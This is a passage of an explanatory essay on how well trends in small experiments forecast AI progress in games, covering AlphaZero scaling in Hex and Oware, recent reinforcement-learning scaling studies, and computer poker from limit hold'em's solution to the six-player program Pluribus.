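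Neumann and Gros could not explain why Hex had a steeper slope. The cause might be the game or the networks, since Jones varied the networks' depth and width, while Neumann and Gros varied only width. A forecaster who used the Hex slope to predict Connect Four results would have expected more than twice the actual gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

In Connect Four and Pentago, the best network size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.62. The researchers extended this trend far beyond their own experiments, to the compute DeepMind had used for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and found that the best networks would be up to a hundred times larger than the real ones. DeepMind may have used networks that were too small, which would be consistent with the long, nearly flat ends of its training curves. But the trend may not apply to Go, chess and shogi, which are much larger games, or to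 DeepMind's different type of network. Small networks also have the advantage of choosing moves faster.

### Games in which larger networks played worse

In Oware, larger networks stopped playing reliably better while the players were still far from perfect. Medium-sized networks beat small ones, but the largest were weaker than some of the smaller ones. Neumann and Gros at first suspected that the format of the board position given to the network caused this.

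Neumann and Gros later found the same reversal in checkers and proposed a different cause in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). Under Zipf's law, the second most common word in a text appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. Board positions in AlphaZero's games followed a similar pattern. In Connect Four, the networks predicted the outcome best from the most common positions, which are mostly openings, and larger networks also learned rarer ones.

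Oware and checkers differ from the other games because players remove pieces as they play. Many games therefore end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become almost as common as the openings. The large Oware networks first learned the openings well, then got worse at them as training continued, while they kept improving on these endings. Playing endings better didn't make up for playing openings worse, because a short search can solve most endings without much help from the network. Neumann and Gros suggest that the networks forgot the openings because the likely result of an opening changes as the players improve, while the result of an ending hardly changes.

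The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem in Oware, and the evidence from checkers is less clear. Still, before spending much on training, a forecaster could check whether games tend to end in a small set of common positions. By this reasoning, chess and Go should be safer to extrapolate, because their games can end in a huge variety of positions.

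### Reinforcement learning since 2025

AlphaZero is one example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested whether such forecasts work in two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Since the players never meet, the Google DeepMind team had each pair attempt the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. This gave every player an Elo rating. The team fitted a straight line to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 operations and used it to predict much larger runs:

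| Game and compute | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot, 10^18 | 1152 | 1111 | +41 |
| Starpilot, 10^19 | 1393 | 1312 | +80 |
| Craftax, 10^18 | 2043 | 2088 | −45 |
| Craftax, 10^19 | 2267 | 2186 | +81 |

An error of 80 points is like predicting a 61% score in a contest that is actually even, which is a good result at a hundred times the compute used to fit the line. The last step in Craftax is less reassuring, because the line predicted a gain of 224 points from 10^18 to 10^19, but the players using the recommended network size gained only about 120. A forecaster extending the line to ten times more compute should expect a larger error.

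Ratings were much easier to extrapolate than raw game scores, which jump when a player learns to collect a new kind of reward. Even so, the overall trend in Craftax didn't show a local reversal, in which a larger network was ahead at 10^14 operations, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think the players were learning to enter a dungeon instead of fighting enemies, which didn't require a bigger network. They doubt that one scaling law (a fitted formula relating performance to resources) can cover every game.

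Developers now also use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics and programming. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted an S-curve to performance over the first 50,000 graphics-processor hours of one run, and it closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. But they had to estimate the curve's ceiling from the data, whereas Jones knew it in advance. The ceiling also depended on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Some choices that looked better on small budgets, such as updating the model on fewer problems at a time, were worse on large ones.

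There may be little sign of a ceiling in early data, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off like the S-curve. Forecasts for mathematics were also more reliable than those for programming and planning.

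The closest recent counterpart to Jones's work on larger boards is *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026). Wang, Wang and colleagues trained language models on artificial logic puzzles and varied the proof depth, the number of deductions in a chain. The training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the depth. With simple "if-then" rules, the exponent was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training. When the rules also included "and", "not", "or" and "for all", the exponent was 2.60, so doubling the depth took about six times as much training (2^2.6 ≈ 6.1).

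The training method also changed the exponent. In one version of the puzzles, it was 1.33 when the problems grew gradually harder and 2.36 when the model trained only on the hardest ones. Those exponents imply that puzzles eight times as deep would need 16 times as much training with the first method and 135 times as much with the second. A forecast from small puzzles therefore holds only if the larger project uses the same kind of logic and the same training method.

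### New methods and new kinds of problem

Jones's forecast had unusually favourable conditions because the training method stayed the same, the problem changed only in size, and perfect play set a known limit. Outside those conditions, small experiments can favour the wrong method. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) finds that the best algorithm with little data need not be the best with a lot.

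A curve can also flatten because of the method rather than the problem. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) describes simulated tasks, some involving cubes and puzzles, on which networks up to 35 times larger often stopped improving or got worse. Changing the method to learn over shorter sequences of actions restored progress. Extending the original curve would have suggested that these tasks were out of reach.

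Go shows how large the effect of a new method can be. At 100 Elo points per doubling of hardware, the best program of 2012 would have needed 32 doublings, or about four billion times as much computation, to make up AlphaGo Zero's lead of 3,200 points. It would have needed even more if the gains from each doubling shrank. Experiments with the older programs on small computers would not have revealed a method that needed less computation.

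For a new kind of problem, the forecaster may also have no suitable measure of size. Adding a row to a Hex board does not change the rules or the aim, but adding players to a poker game changes what counts as good play.

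## How steadily did computers advance on two-player poker?

The size of a version of heads-up (two-player) poker can be measured by the number of different situations in which a player has to make a decision. Between 2005 and 2015, researchers solved larger and larger versions, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

### Hidden information and exploitability

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player gets two private cards, and up to five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. Limit hold'em fixes the size of bets and caps the number of raises, while no-limit hold'em lets players bet anything up to all their chips.

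Poker players can't see each other's cards, so many states of the game look the same to them. A group of states that the player to act can't tell apart is called an information set. On the last betting round, for example, a player sees seven cards, and the opponent may hold any of 990 pairs from the other 45 (45 × 44/2). Those 990 states form one information set, so the player must use the same strategy in all of them. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted 3.16 × 10^17 states in heads-up limit hold'em but only 3.19 × 10^14 information sets. Suits are interchangeable, so information sets that differ only in their suits can be merged, which leaves 1.38 × 10^13.

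An opponent can take advantage of a player who always bluffs or never does, so a strategy has to give a probability for each action at each information set. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. If one player instead chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, gaining a quarter of a point per game on average. A strategy's exploitability is the average amount it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it, which is a quarter of a point per game in this example and zero for an equilibrium strategy.

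The dealer has an advantage in poker, so researchers average exploitability over both seats. They measure it in milliblinds per hand. A milliblind is a thousandth of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Someone who folds every hand loses 750 milliblinds per hand, and professionals aim to win at least 50.

### How a program learns from regret

In 2007, researchers at the University of Alberta introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which finds an approximate equilibrium through self-play. An action's regret is how much more the program would have won by choosing it. Suppose the program plays rock against paper and loses a point. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. The program then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, playing paper a third of the time and scissors two-thirds.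 Its opponent learns in the same way, so neither side keeps making the same mistake for long.

In poker, CFR keeps a separate regret for each action at every information set. On each pass through the game, it calculates how much more or less each action would win than the current strategy, on average, against the cards the opponent might hold. It weights this difference by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to that situation, then adds the result to the action's regret. The strategies can keep changing from pass to pass, but their average approaches a Nash equilibrium.

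CFR also needs much less memory than the earlier method, linear programming. For a game with a thousand times as many information sets, CFR needs a thousand times as much memory, while efficient linear programming needs a million times as much because its memory use grows with the square of the number of information sets.

### The size of the largest solved game

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, traced how the record grew:

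| Date | Game | Information sets | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Rhode Island hold'em, invented for research | 3.94 million | linear programming |
| 2012 | a simplified heads-up limit hold'em | 38 billion | CFR |
| January 2015 | full heads-up limit hold'em | 13.8 trillion | CFR+ |

In 1997 the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to" solve full-scale poker. Koller was a leading expert who had helped develop the linear programming method behind the 2005 result.

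A forecaster in 2012 could have extended the line through the first two results. The record had grown by

log₁₀(38 billion / 3.94 million) = 3.98 orders of magnitude

in seven years, or 0.57 a year. Full limit hold'em was still larger by

log₁₀(13.8 trillion / 38 billion) = 2.56 orders of magnitude,

which would take another 4.5 years (2.56/0.57). The forecast is therefore 2016 or 2017, and the actual announcement came about two years early. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a discontinuity of about two years, well below its ten-year bar.

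This is a good result, but two points are weak evidence for a trend. A straight line always passes through two points, so the fit can't show how far results usually fall from the line. The forecast holds up fairly well if one of the points is wrong. If the 2005 game had been ten times larger, the remaining growth would have taken 6.0 years instead of 4.5, and if it had been ten times smaller, 3.6 years. The greater risk is that the rate would change. The two results came from different methods, so the forecast depends on researchers continuing to find better ones at about the same pace. The calculation also uses hindsight, because the choice of these two points comes from an account written after the game was solved.

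### Why the solution came early

In March 2013, Johanson estimated that solving limit hold'em with standard CFR would take 523 terabytes of memory. He called this intractable on conventional hardware but conceivable as hardware improved. Less than two years later, Bowling and colleagues, including Johanson, had solved the game using 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

Much of the credit belongs to Oskari Tammelin, a hobbyist who devised both the compression and a faster algorithm, CFR+. Under ordinary CFR, an action that has done badly can build up a large negative regret. If its regret is −100, it must make up all 100 points before the program tries it again. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero after every pass, so the program returns to an action as soon as it proves useful. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), CFR+ also updates the two players in turn and gives later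 passes more weight in the average. In tests in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014), it converged more than ten times faster than CFR.

To save space, the team rounded the stored numbers to integers and compressed them, which shrank the regrets by a factor of about 13. They kept the data on disks instead of in main memory, which added only about 5% to the running time. The current CFR+ strategy became good enough by itself, so they didn't need to store an average.

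Cutting memory from 523 terabytes to 10.9 is a 48-fold saving, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. At 0.57 orders of magnitude a year, that equals about three years of progress, more than enough to explain the early arrival. The comparison is rough, since some older versions of CFR also used less memory than the standard one.

### What it took to solve limit hold'em

The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, or about 900 core-years. After 1,579 passes through the game, the strategy, which is played by a program called Cepheus, had an exploitability of 0.986 milliblinds a hand.

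Since 0.986 is not zero, Bowling and colleagues describe the game as "essentially" solved. They set the threshold by imagining someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That comes to 61.3 million hands. Luck makes the result of a single hand vary with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of 5/√61,300,000. Multiplying by 1.64, the usual factor for 95% confidence in one direction, gives

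1.64 × 5/√61,300,000 = 0.00105 big blinds,

or about one milliblind. An opponent who knew the whole strategy and never made a mistake would therefore still have about a one-in-twenty chance of being behind after a lifetime of play.

### Programs beat professionals before they solved the game

Computers reached professional level at limit hold'em long before Cepheus. In 2007 the University of Alberta's program Polaris played two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. According to the university's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, the two sides showed no statistically significant difference in skill over 3,990 duplicated hands. In 2008 an improved Polaris beat a team of professionals.

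Polaris was far from an equilibrium. It used strategies from simplified versions of the game, the largest of which had 266 million information sets, about 1/52,000 as many as the full game. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way to calculate exploitability exactly for limit hold'em and measured the five strategies that made up the 2008 program. Their exploitability ranged from 227 to 264 milliblinds a hand, over four times what a professional hopes to win. The professionals who lost to Polaris had not found these weaknesses during a match.

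Results between programs don't track exploitability closely either. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in one event of the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, had an exploitability of 300. The least exploitable entrant that Johanson and colleagues measured had an exploitability of 135, but it lost to Rockhopper by about 3 milliblinds a hand. Low exploitability limits a program's losses, but a program can win more by exploiting weak opponents.

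Solving limit hold'em and beating its best players therefore needed separate forecasts. Using the size curve to predict when professionals would lose would have given a date eight or nine years too late.

### No-limit poker breaks the curve

No-limit hold'em is far too large to solve as Cepheus solved the limit game. Johanson counted the information sets in the versions that the Annual Computer Poker Competition used. Extending the same line from limit hold'em in 2015 at 0.57 orders a year gives these dates:

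| Heads-up no-limit version | Information sets | Orders of magnitude above limit hold'em | Extrapolated date of solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 competition | 6.0 × 10^46 | 33.6 | 2074 |
| Competition from 2010 | 2.8 × 10^160 | 147.3 | 2273 |

In both versions, players start each hand with 200 big blinds. The later version divides a big blind into 100 chips instead of two, which allows many more bet sizes. This finer division moves the forecast by two centuries, although Johanson notes that a player gains little from distinguishing a bet of $99 from one of $101. The number of information sets was a sensible measure while researchers were trying to store a complete solution, but it is a poor measure of how hard no-limit poker is to play well. Solving the later version with standard CFR would take about 10^138 yottabytes of memory, where a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes.

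Programmers instead solved a simplified version of no-limit poker, known as an abstraction, which grouped similar cards and allowed only a few bet sizes. If an opponent made a different bet, the program treated it as the nearest allowed size. Claudico, from Carnegie Mellon University, used this approach against four leading specialists in April and May 2015. The organisers dealt each set of cards twice, with the sides reversed, to reduce the effect of luck (Ganzfried, 2015, *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*).

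Claudico lost $732,713 in play money over 80,000 hands. *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) gives the big blind as $100, so the loss was 7,327 big blinds, or about 92 milliblinds a hand. Carnegie Mellon's press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the result a statistical tie because the margin fell just short of significance. The margin was still nearly twice the win rate professionals aim for, and three of the four human players finished ahead.

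In the same press release, Jason Les, one of the four players, said that Claudico had improved hugely on a version from eight months earlier. According to the release, the program might need only another year at that rate to become clearly better than professionals. It took about 20 months. This trend forecast was much closer than anything based on the size curve, although it rested on one player's impression of two programs.

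Adding detail to abstractions might not have been enough. Lisý and Bowling (2017), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested four strong programs that relied on abstraction, including two of the top three in the 2016 competition. Each could lose more than 3,000 milliblinds a hand to the right opponent, four times what it would lose by folding every hand. In that competition, less than 24 milliblinds a hand had separated the top three programs. Lisý and Bowling expected that closely approximating an equilibrium in no-limit poker would take a "substantial paradigm shift".

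### Solving the game during play

Chess and Go programs had long searched ahead from the current position, but this doesn't carry over easily to poker. How often a player should call a large bet on the last round depends on how often the opponent would make that bet with weak cards. That in turn depends on what the opponent could have won by playing those cards differently earlier. A program therefore cannot solve the rest of the hand (the subgame) in isolation, as *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains.

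*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) solved this problem by keeping two lists. One gives the probability of each pair of cards DeepStack might hold, given how it has played. The other gives the most the opponent should be able to win with each pair they might hold. At every turn, DeepStack uses CFR to find a strategy for the next part of the hand that keeps the opponent's winnings within those limits. It then makes its move and discards the strategy.

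DeepStack also searches only a few actions ahead, and a neural network trained on millions of random poker situations estimates what each pair of cards is worth beyond that point. This cuts the problem from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17, and considering only a few bet sizes cuts it to about 10^7. One graphics card can solve a problem of that size in under five seconds.

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm developed independently at Carnegie Mellon, computed a strategy for the whole game in advance using an abstraction, a simplified version of the game. It followed this "blueprint" in the first two betting rounds, then solved the remaining subgame in more detail from the third round on. If the opponent made a bet missing from the abstraction, Libratus solved a new subgame that included the exact bet. Overnight, it also added to the blueprint some of the early bet sizes its opponents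 used most.

The matches were as follows, with a positive margin meaning that the program won:

| Program | Date | Opponents | Hands | Margin (milliblinds a hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | April–May 2015 | 4 heads-up specialists | 80,000 | −92 |
| DeepStack | November–December 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +492 |
| Libratus | January 2017 | 4 heads-up specialists | 120,000 | +147 |

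DeepStack's larger margin does not show that it was stronger than Libratus. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the heads-up game. Only 11 of the 33 completed the 3,000 hands that Moravčík and colleagues had asked for, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Libratus faced a harder test, since its opponents shared a $200,000 prize fund partly according to their results, and it beat all four. Two of them, Jason Les and Dong Kim, had also played Claudico.

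Brown and Sandholm measured how much solving subgames contributed to Libratus's play. Its blueprint alone lost to their previous program, Baby Tartanian8, by 8 milliblinds a hand, with a margin of error of 15. With subgame solving, Libratus won by 63, with a margin of error of 28. In a smaller poker game where they could measure exploitability exactly, it was 1,465 when the program rounded an unfamiliar bet to a familiar one, and 119 when it solved a new subgame instead.

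Neither DeepStack nor Libratus solved no-limit poker. Lisý and Bowling's test found no way to exploit DeepStack, but the test can miss weaknesses. It lost heavily to another program even though a more thorough calculation beat that program by 90 milliblinds a hand. DeepStack and Libratus became better than professionals by computing good play only for situations that came up, so they did not need the complete solution that the size curve measured.

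Algorithms continued to improve after 2017. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) introduced a version of CFR that beat CFR+ in every game tested. Yet in 2021, limit hold'em was still the largest hidden-information game played by humans that anyone had solved. Playing strength improved instead through more efficient ways to solve subgames. A program using the method in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) defeated earlier top programs with orders of magnitude less computation, and Pluribus, a six-player poker program, later built on that method.

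## Could success at six-player poker have been forecast from two-player poker?

Libratus and DeepStack faced one opponent at a time, but the most popular form of poker is six-player no-limit hold'em. A forecaster in early 2017 could have treated the number of players as one more measure of a game's size, like the number of rows on a Hex board, and asked how soon programs would progress from two players to six.

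### Two forecasts from early 2017

A month after Libratus's victory, Noam Brown, who built the program with Tuomas Sandholm, said that with some minor improvements it could be beating humans at six-player poker within two years (Pempus, 2017, *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max*). He added that its techniques generally worked well with more than two players. Programs had beaten professionals at limit hold'em in 2008, solved that game in 2015 and now won at no-limit. The latest success had also come sooner than people expected. Betting sites had made Libratus a 4-to-1 underdog, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*.

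Bloomberg News (2017) reported that there was "no clear path" from Libratus and DeepStack to a program that could be counted on to beat a group of flawed humans, because the equilibrium strategies behind both programs stop working with more players. Brown shared some of this worry, telling Pempus that a player with a perfect equilibrium strategy could still lose money if the others colluded, and that it was not really feasible to measure whether one program was better than five humans.

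Sandholm and Brown, the two people who knew Libratus best, apparently had very different expectations, and Sandholm seems to have been the more doubtful. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold* (2019), he said he had never imagined reaching this point in his lifetime. He said this after the event, so it is weaker evidence of what he expected than a forecast recorded beforehand.

### Why a third player matters

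In two-player poker, whatever one player loses, the other wins. An opponent can't gain by deviating from an equilibrium, so a player who keeps to it won't lose on average, provided that both take each seat equally often. With three players, one player's mistake can also cost a second player money, while the third collects from both.

Michael Bowling, who led the DeepStack team, told Bloomberg News that he had three programs play one another. Two used his laboratory's closest approximation to perfect play, and the third raised recklessly. The reckless program lost a little, one of the near-perfect programs won a lot, and the other lost heavily.

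Another problem arises even when everyone plays sensibly. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes a game in which three players simultaneously choose where to set up their stands among 12 spots around an island, numbered like a clock. Each player earns a dollar for every spot between their stand and the next one in each direction, so the three players' earnings add up to $24. If exactly two players choose the same spot, they get $6 each and the third gets $12.

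If the stands are four spots apart, everyone earns $8 and nobody can gain by moving alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. But there are four evenly spaced sets of spots. Suppose each player has a different one in mind:

| Player | Equilibrium in mind | Spot chosen | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 12, 4 and 8 | 12 | 1 + 10 = $11 |
| Bob | 1, 5 and 9 | 1 | 1 + 1 = $2 |
| Candy | 2, 6 and 10 | 2 | 1 + 10 = $11 |

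Each of the three players has used a strategy from an equilibrium, yet Bob earns the lowest amount possible. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game (one in which the players' gains and losses cancel out), because one player's equilibrium strategy is safe against every equilibrium strategy of the other.

Two players can also gang up on the third. If Alice and Bob stand opposite each other, Candy gets $6 wherever she goes, and Alice and Bob share the other $18. In competitions between programs written by different teams, two of the three players stood opposite each other in 68% of rounds in 2009 and 97% in 2010, compared with about 23% for random play. So independent programs can learn to coordinate, but they can't work out whom to coordinate with by computing an equilibrium in advance.

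Equilibria are also harder to find with more players. Gibson (2013) notes in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that the problem is PPAD-complete, a class of problems with no known efficient general method. With more than two players, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the self-play method behind the two-player programs, is no longer guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2020) cites earlier work in which CFR came close to an equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker, a tiny game with one card per player, but not in the larger three-player Leduc hold'em.

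### The three-player evidence

CFR nevertheless produced the winning programs in three-player limit hold'em at the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Gibson had the winners from four successive years play one another:

| Winner from | Average result against the other three (milliblinds a hand) |
|---|---|
| 2009 | −26 |
| 2010 | −10 |
| 2011 | +11 |
| 2012 | +24 |

The programs improved steadily, by about 17 milliblinds a year (50 over three years). But these results only compare programs with one another, so a forecaster could not have used them to predict when programs would reach the level of human professionals.

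Gibson, who built the 2012 winner, also offered a partial explanation for CFR's success. Some actions are worse than an alternative whatever the opponents do. Once players stop using these, other actions may become bad in the same way. Gibson proved that, under certain conditions, CFR learns to avoid all such actions. In a small poker game, avoiding them was enough to win a mock tournament. The proof is much weaker than a guarantee of not losing, but it gave forecasters in 2017 a reason to expect CFR to play reasonably even if it didn't reach an equilibrium.

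Equilibrium strategies can also do well without a guarantee. In *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018), a program that played an exact equilibrium of three-player Kuhn poker beat all ten programs from a class project. The result is encouraging, but playing student programs in a toy game is a much weaker test than playing professionals.

### How Pluribus plays

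Brown and Sandholm introduced Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (July 2019). They aimed to beat elite professionals consistently rather than to find an equilibrium.

Like Libratus, Pluribus starts from a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game that it computes in advance by playing against copies of itself. The copies play at random at first and improve through a version of CFR that, on each pass, simulates one hand and updates one player's strategy instead of going through the entire game.

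The earliest passes contain mostly bad play, which would otherwise influence the regrets for a long time. In the first part of training, Pluribus therefore weights the passes so that the second counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. After 100 passes, the first accounts for 1/5,050 of the total weight (1/(1 + 2 + ... + 100)) instead of 1/100.

Pluribus also relies on abstraction, as earlier programs did. It considers between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision and groups similar hands together, such as a ten-high straight and a nine-high straight. These groupings can hide differences that matter against experts, so during a match Pluribus uses them only to reason about future betting rounds, never the current one.

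The blueprint is detailed enough for most decisions in the first betting round. After that, Pluribus searches for a better strategy as it plays. Libratus searched to the end of the hand, but this would take too much computation with six players, so Pluribus looks only a few moves ahead. It must therefore estimate the value of each position where the search stops, which depends on how everyone will play from there.

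A program that assumes its opponents will follow a single fixed strategy for the rest of the hand could choose a strategy that is easy to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who assumes that the opponent will choose each move a third of the time will calculate that always playing rock is as good as anything else. The opponent can then switch to paper and win every time. Pluribus instead lets each remaining player in its search choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint, and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. An unbalanced strategy does badly in this search because the simulated opponents can switch to a continuation that beats it.

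Pluribus must also avoid revealing its cards through its bets. If it bet only with its best hands, opponents would always fold when it bet. It therefore works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, and balances its play across them, before acting on its real cards. A search takes between 1 and 33 seconds on two ordinary processors.

### Five humans with one program, and one human with five

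Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In the first, it played five professionals at a time from a pool of 13, over 12 days. In the second, two professionals each played alone against five copies of it. A positive figure means that Pluribus won:

| Format and opponents | Hands | Win rate (milliblinds a hand) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one Pluribus | 10,000 | +48 | 25 | 0.028 |
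| One human, five copies: Darren Elias | 5,000 | +40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| One human, five copies: Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | +25 | 20 | 0.107 |
| One human, five copies: both players combined | 10,000 | +32 | 15 | 0.014 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if Pluribus were only good enough to break even. Ten thousand hands would normally be too few to separate skill from luck, so Brown and Sandholm used a technique that estimates how much luck contributed to each result and subtracts it. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, says the technique reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of about ten.

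Professionals regard 48 milliblinds a hand as a very high win rate at a six-player table, but the size of Pluribus's advantage is uncertain. The usual 95% interval, 48 ± 1.96 × 25, runs from −1 to 97. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which tested only whether Pluribus was profitable. A two-sided test of the same result would give a p-value of about 0.055, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The second format adds separate evidence in Pluribus's favour.

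After Brown and Sandholm submitted the final version of their paper, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best six-player cash-game player, also played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Facebook AI reports that he lost 5 milliblinds a hand, with a standard error of 10. A break-even program would do at least that well about 31% of the time, so this match doesn't show that Pluribus was better than he was.

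The table with five humans was the better test of the pessimistic forecast. In the other format, five of the six players used strategies from the same self-play, so they were unlikely to clash as the lemonade sellers do when they aim for different equilibria. Pluribus still won against five professionals, who had no reason to play the strategies it had practised against.

All the humans in both formats were experts, so neither format tested Bowling's example of a reckless player who ruins a good one. Brown had told Pempus that humans were still better at taking advantage of weak players. Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents, so a person who does might win more than Pluribus at a table of amateurs.

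### How the forecasts did

*Science* received the Pluribus paper on 31 May 2019, less than four months after the two years in Brown's forecast ended. He was right about the direction of progress and almost right about the date, but wrong that the improvements would be minor. Facebook AI says that the earlier techniques could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computation. Brown was also wrong that nobody could feasibly measure one program against five humans, since he and Sandholm later did it.

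The pessimists were right that the guarantee disappears with a third player, but they wrongly inferred that a program without it could not beat experts. Brown said in a *Nature* news story, reposted by Kyung Hee University, that many AI researchers had thought this impossible with his team's techniques.

A forecast of computing time based on the size of the game would have been badly wrong. Before any public cards appear, one opponent can hold 1,225 pairs of cards (50 × 49/2). Five opponents can hold about 1.2 × 10^15 combinations of pairs, roughly a trillion times as many. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) says that Libratus needed around 15 million core-hours to develop its strategies. Multiplying that figure by a trillion gives about 10^19 core-hours for six players.

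Computing Pluribus's blueprint took 12,400 core-hours, or eight days on one 64-core server, and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Libratus had required about 1,200 times as much computation for two-player poker.

The comparison is imperfect because Pluribus does much of its computation during play. But it used little computing power there too, running on 28 processor cores against 1,400 for Libratus. Because Pluribus sampled hands, used a coarse blueprint and searched only a few moves ahead, the computation it needed did not have to grow with the size of the full game. Forecasters could not have predicted this from the computing power Libratus used, because Libratus relied on an older search method.

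In an interview between the Libratus and Pluribus matches (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Tuomas Sandholm*), Sandholm warned that many techniques that look good on small games stop looking good on large ones, and that projections from small games can be "very misleading", at least in this field. Six-player poker shows that such projections can also be too pessimistic. A version of CFR produced Pluribus, even though CFR had failed to find an equilibrium in three-player Leduc hold'em, a smaller game.

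### A larger number or a different kind of game?

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who was not involved in Pluribus, told Scientific American that the two-player techniques had already "worked pretty well in three-player environments", but he thought nobody could be sure they were good enough to match the best professionals. In NYU Tandon's *No limit*, Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, calls the seemingly incremental step from two players to six "actually a big deal", because the other games researchers were studying had no multiplayer aspect at all.

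The steps along an axis of player numbers are not alike. Going from two players to three removes the guarantee that an equilibrium strategy won't lose, while adding three more makes the game much larger but removes no further guarantee of that kind. In Hex, each new row only increases the compute needed to learn perfect play, so Jones could extend a fitted line to slightly larger boards with some confidence.

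The three-player results were therefore more relevant to a six-player forecast than another two-player victory would have been, because they came from games that also lacked the guarantee. They were encouraging, but they involved limit betting and no human professionals, so they supported a forecast that programs would play six-player poker well, but not a forecast of when programs would beat the best humans. Brown's forecast of two years depended on his judgement of how fast his field was moving.

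A better explanation of why self-play works in multiplayer poker came only after Pluribus. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright (2023) consider games in which each player's winnings are the sum of their results in separate two-player contests against each opponent. If each contest is zero-sum, methods like CFR approach an equilibrium even with many players.

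That is not enough to protect a player against newcomers. In one of their examples, two players concentrate on attacking each other, so a third can safely relax. If both attack the third player instead, the relaxed strategy loses twice. MacQueen and Wright therefore add a second condition, that an equilibrium of the whole game must also be close to an equilibrium in each two-player contest. When a game comes close to meeting both conditions, they can prove a limit on how much worse a self-play strategy will do against new opponents.

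Their experiments with Leduc poker suggest that self-play settles on strategies that roughly meet both conditions. If the same is true of six-player hold'em, it would explain why Pluribus did well without a general guarantee. But Leduc is a very small game, and a forecaster in 2017 did not have this result.

Pluribus did not solve six-player poker. Unlike Cepheus in limit hold'em, it has no proven limit on its losses, and its algorithms are not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. Even a player using an exact equilibrium strategy could still lose to a particular mix of opponents. The matches also covered only one form of the game, in which every player started each hand with 100 big blinds, whereas players in a real tournament end up with different numbers of chips.

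### Stratego, Hanabi and Diplomacy

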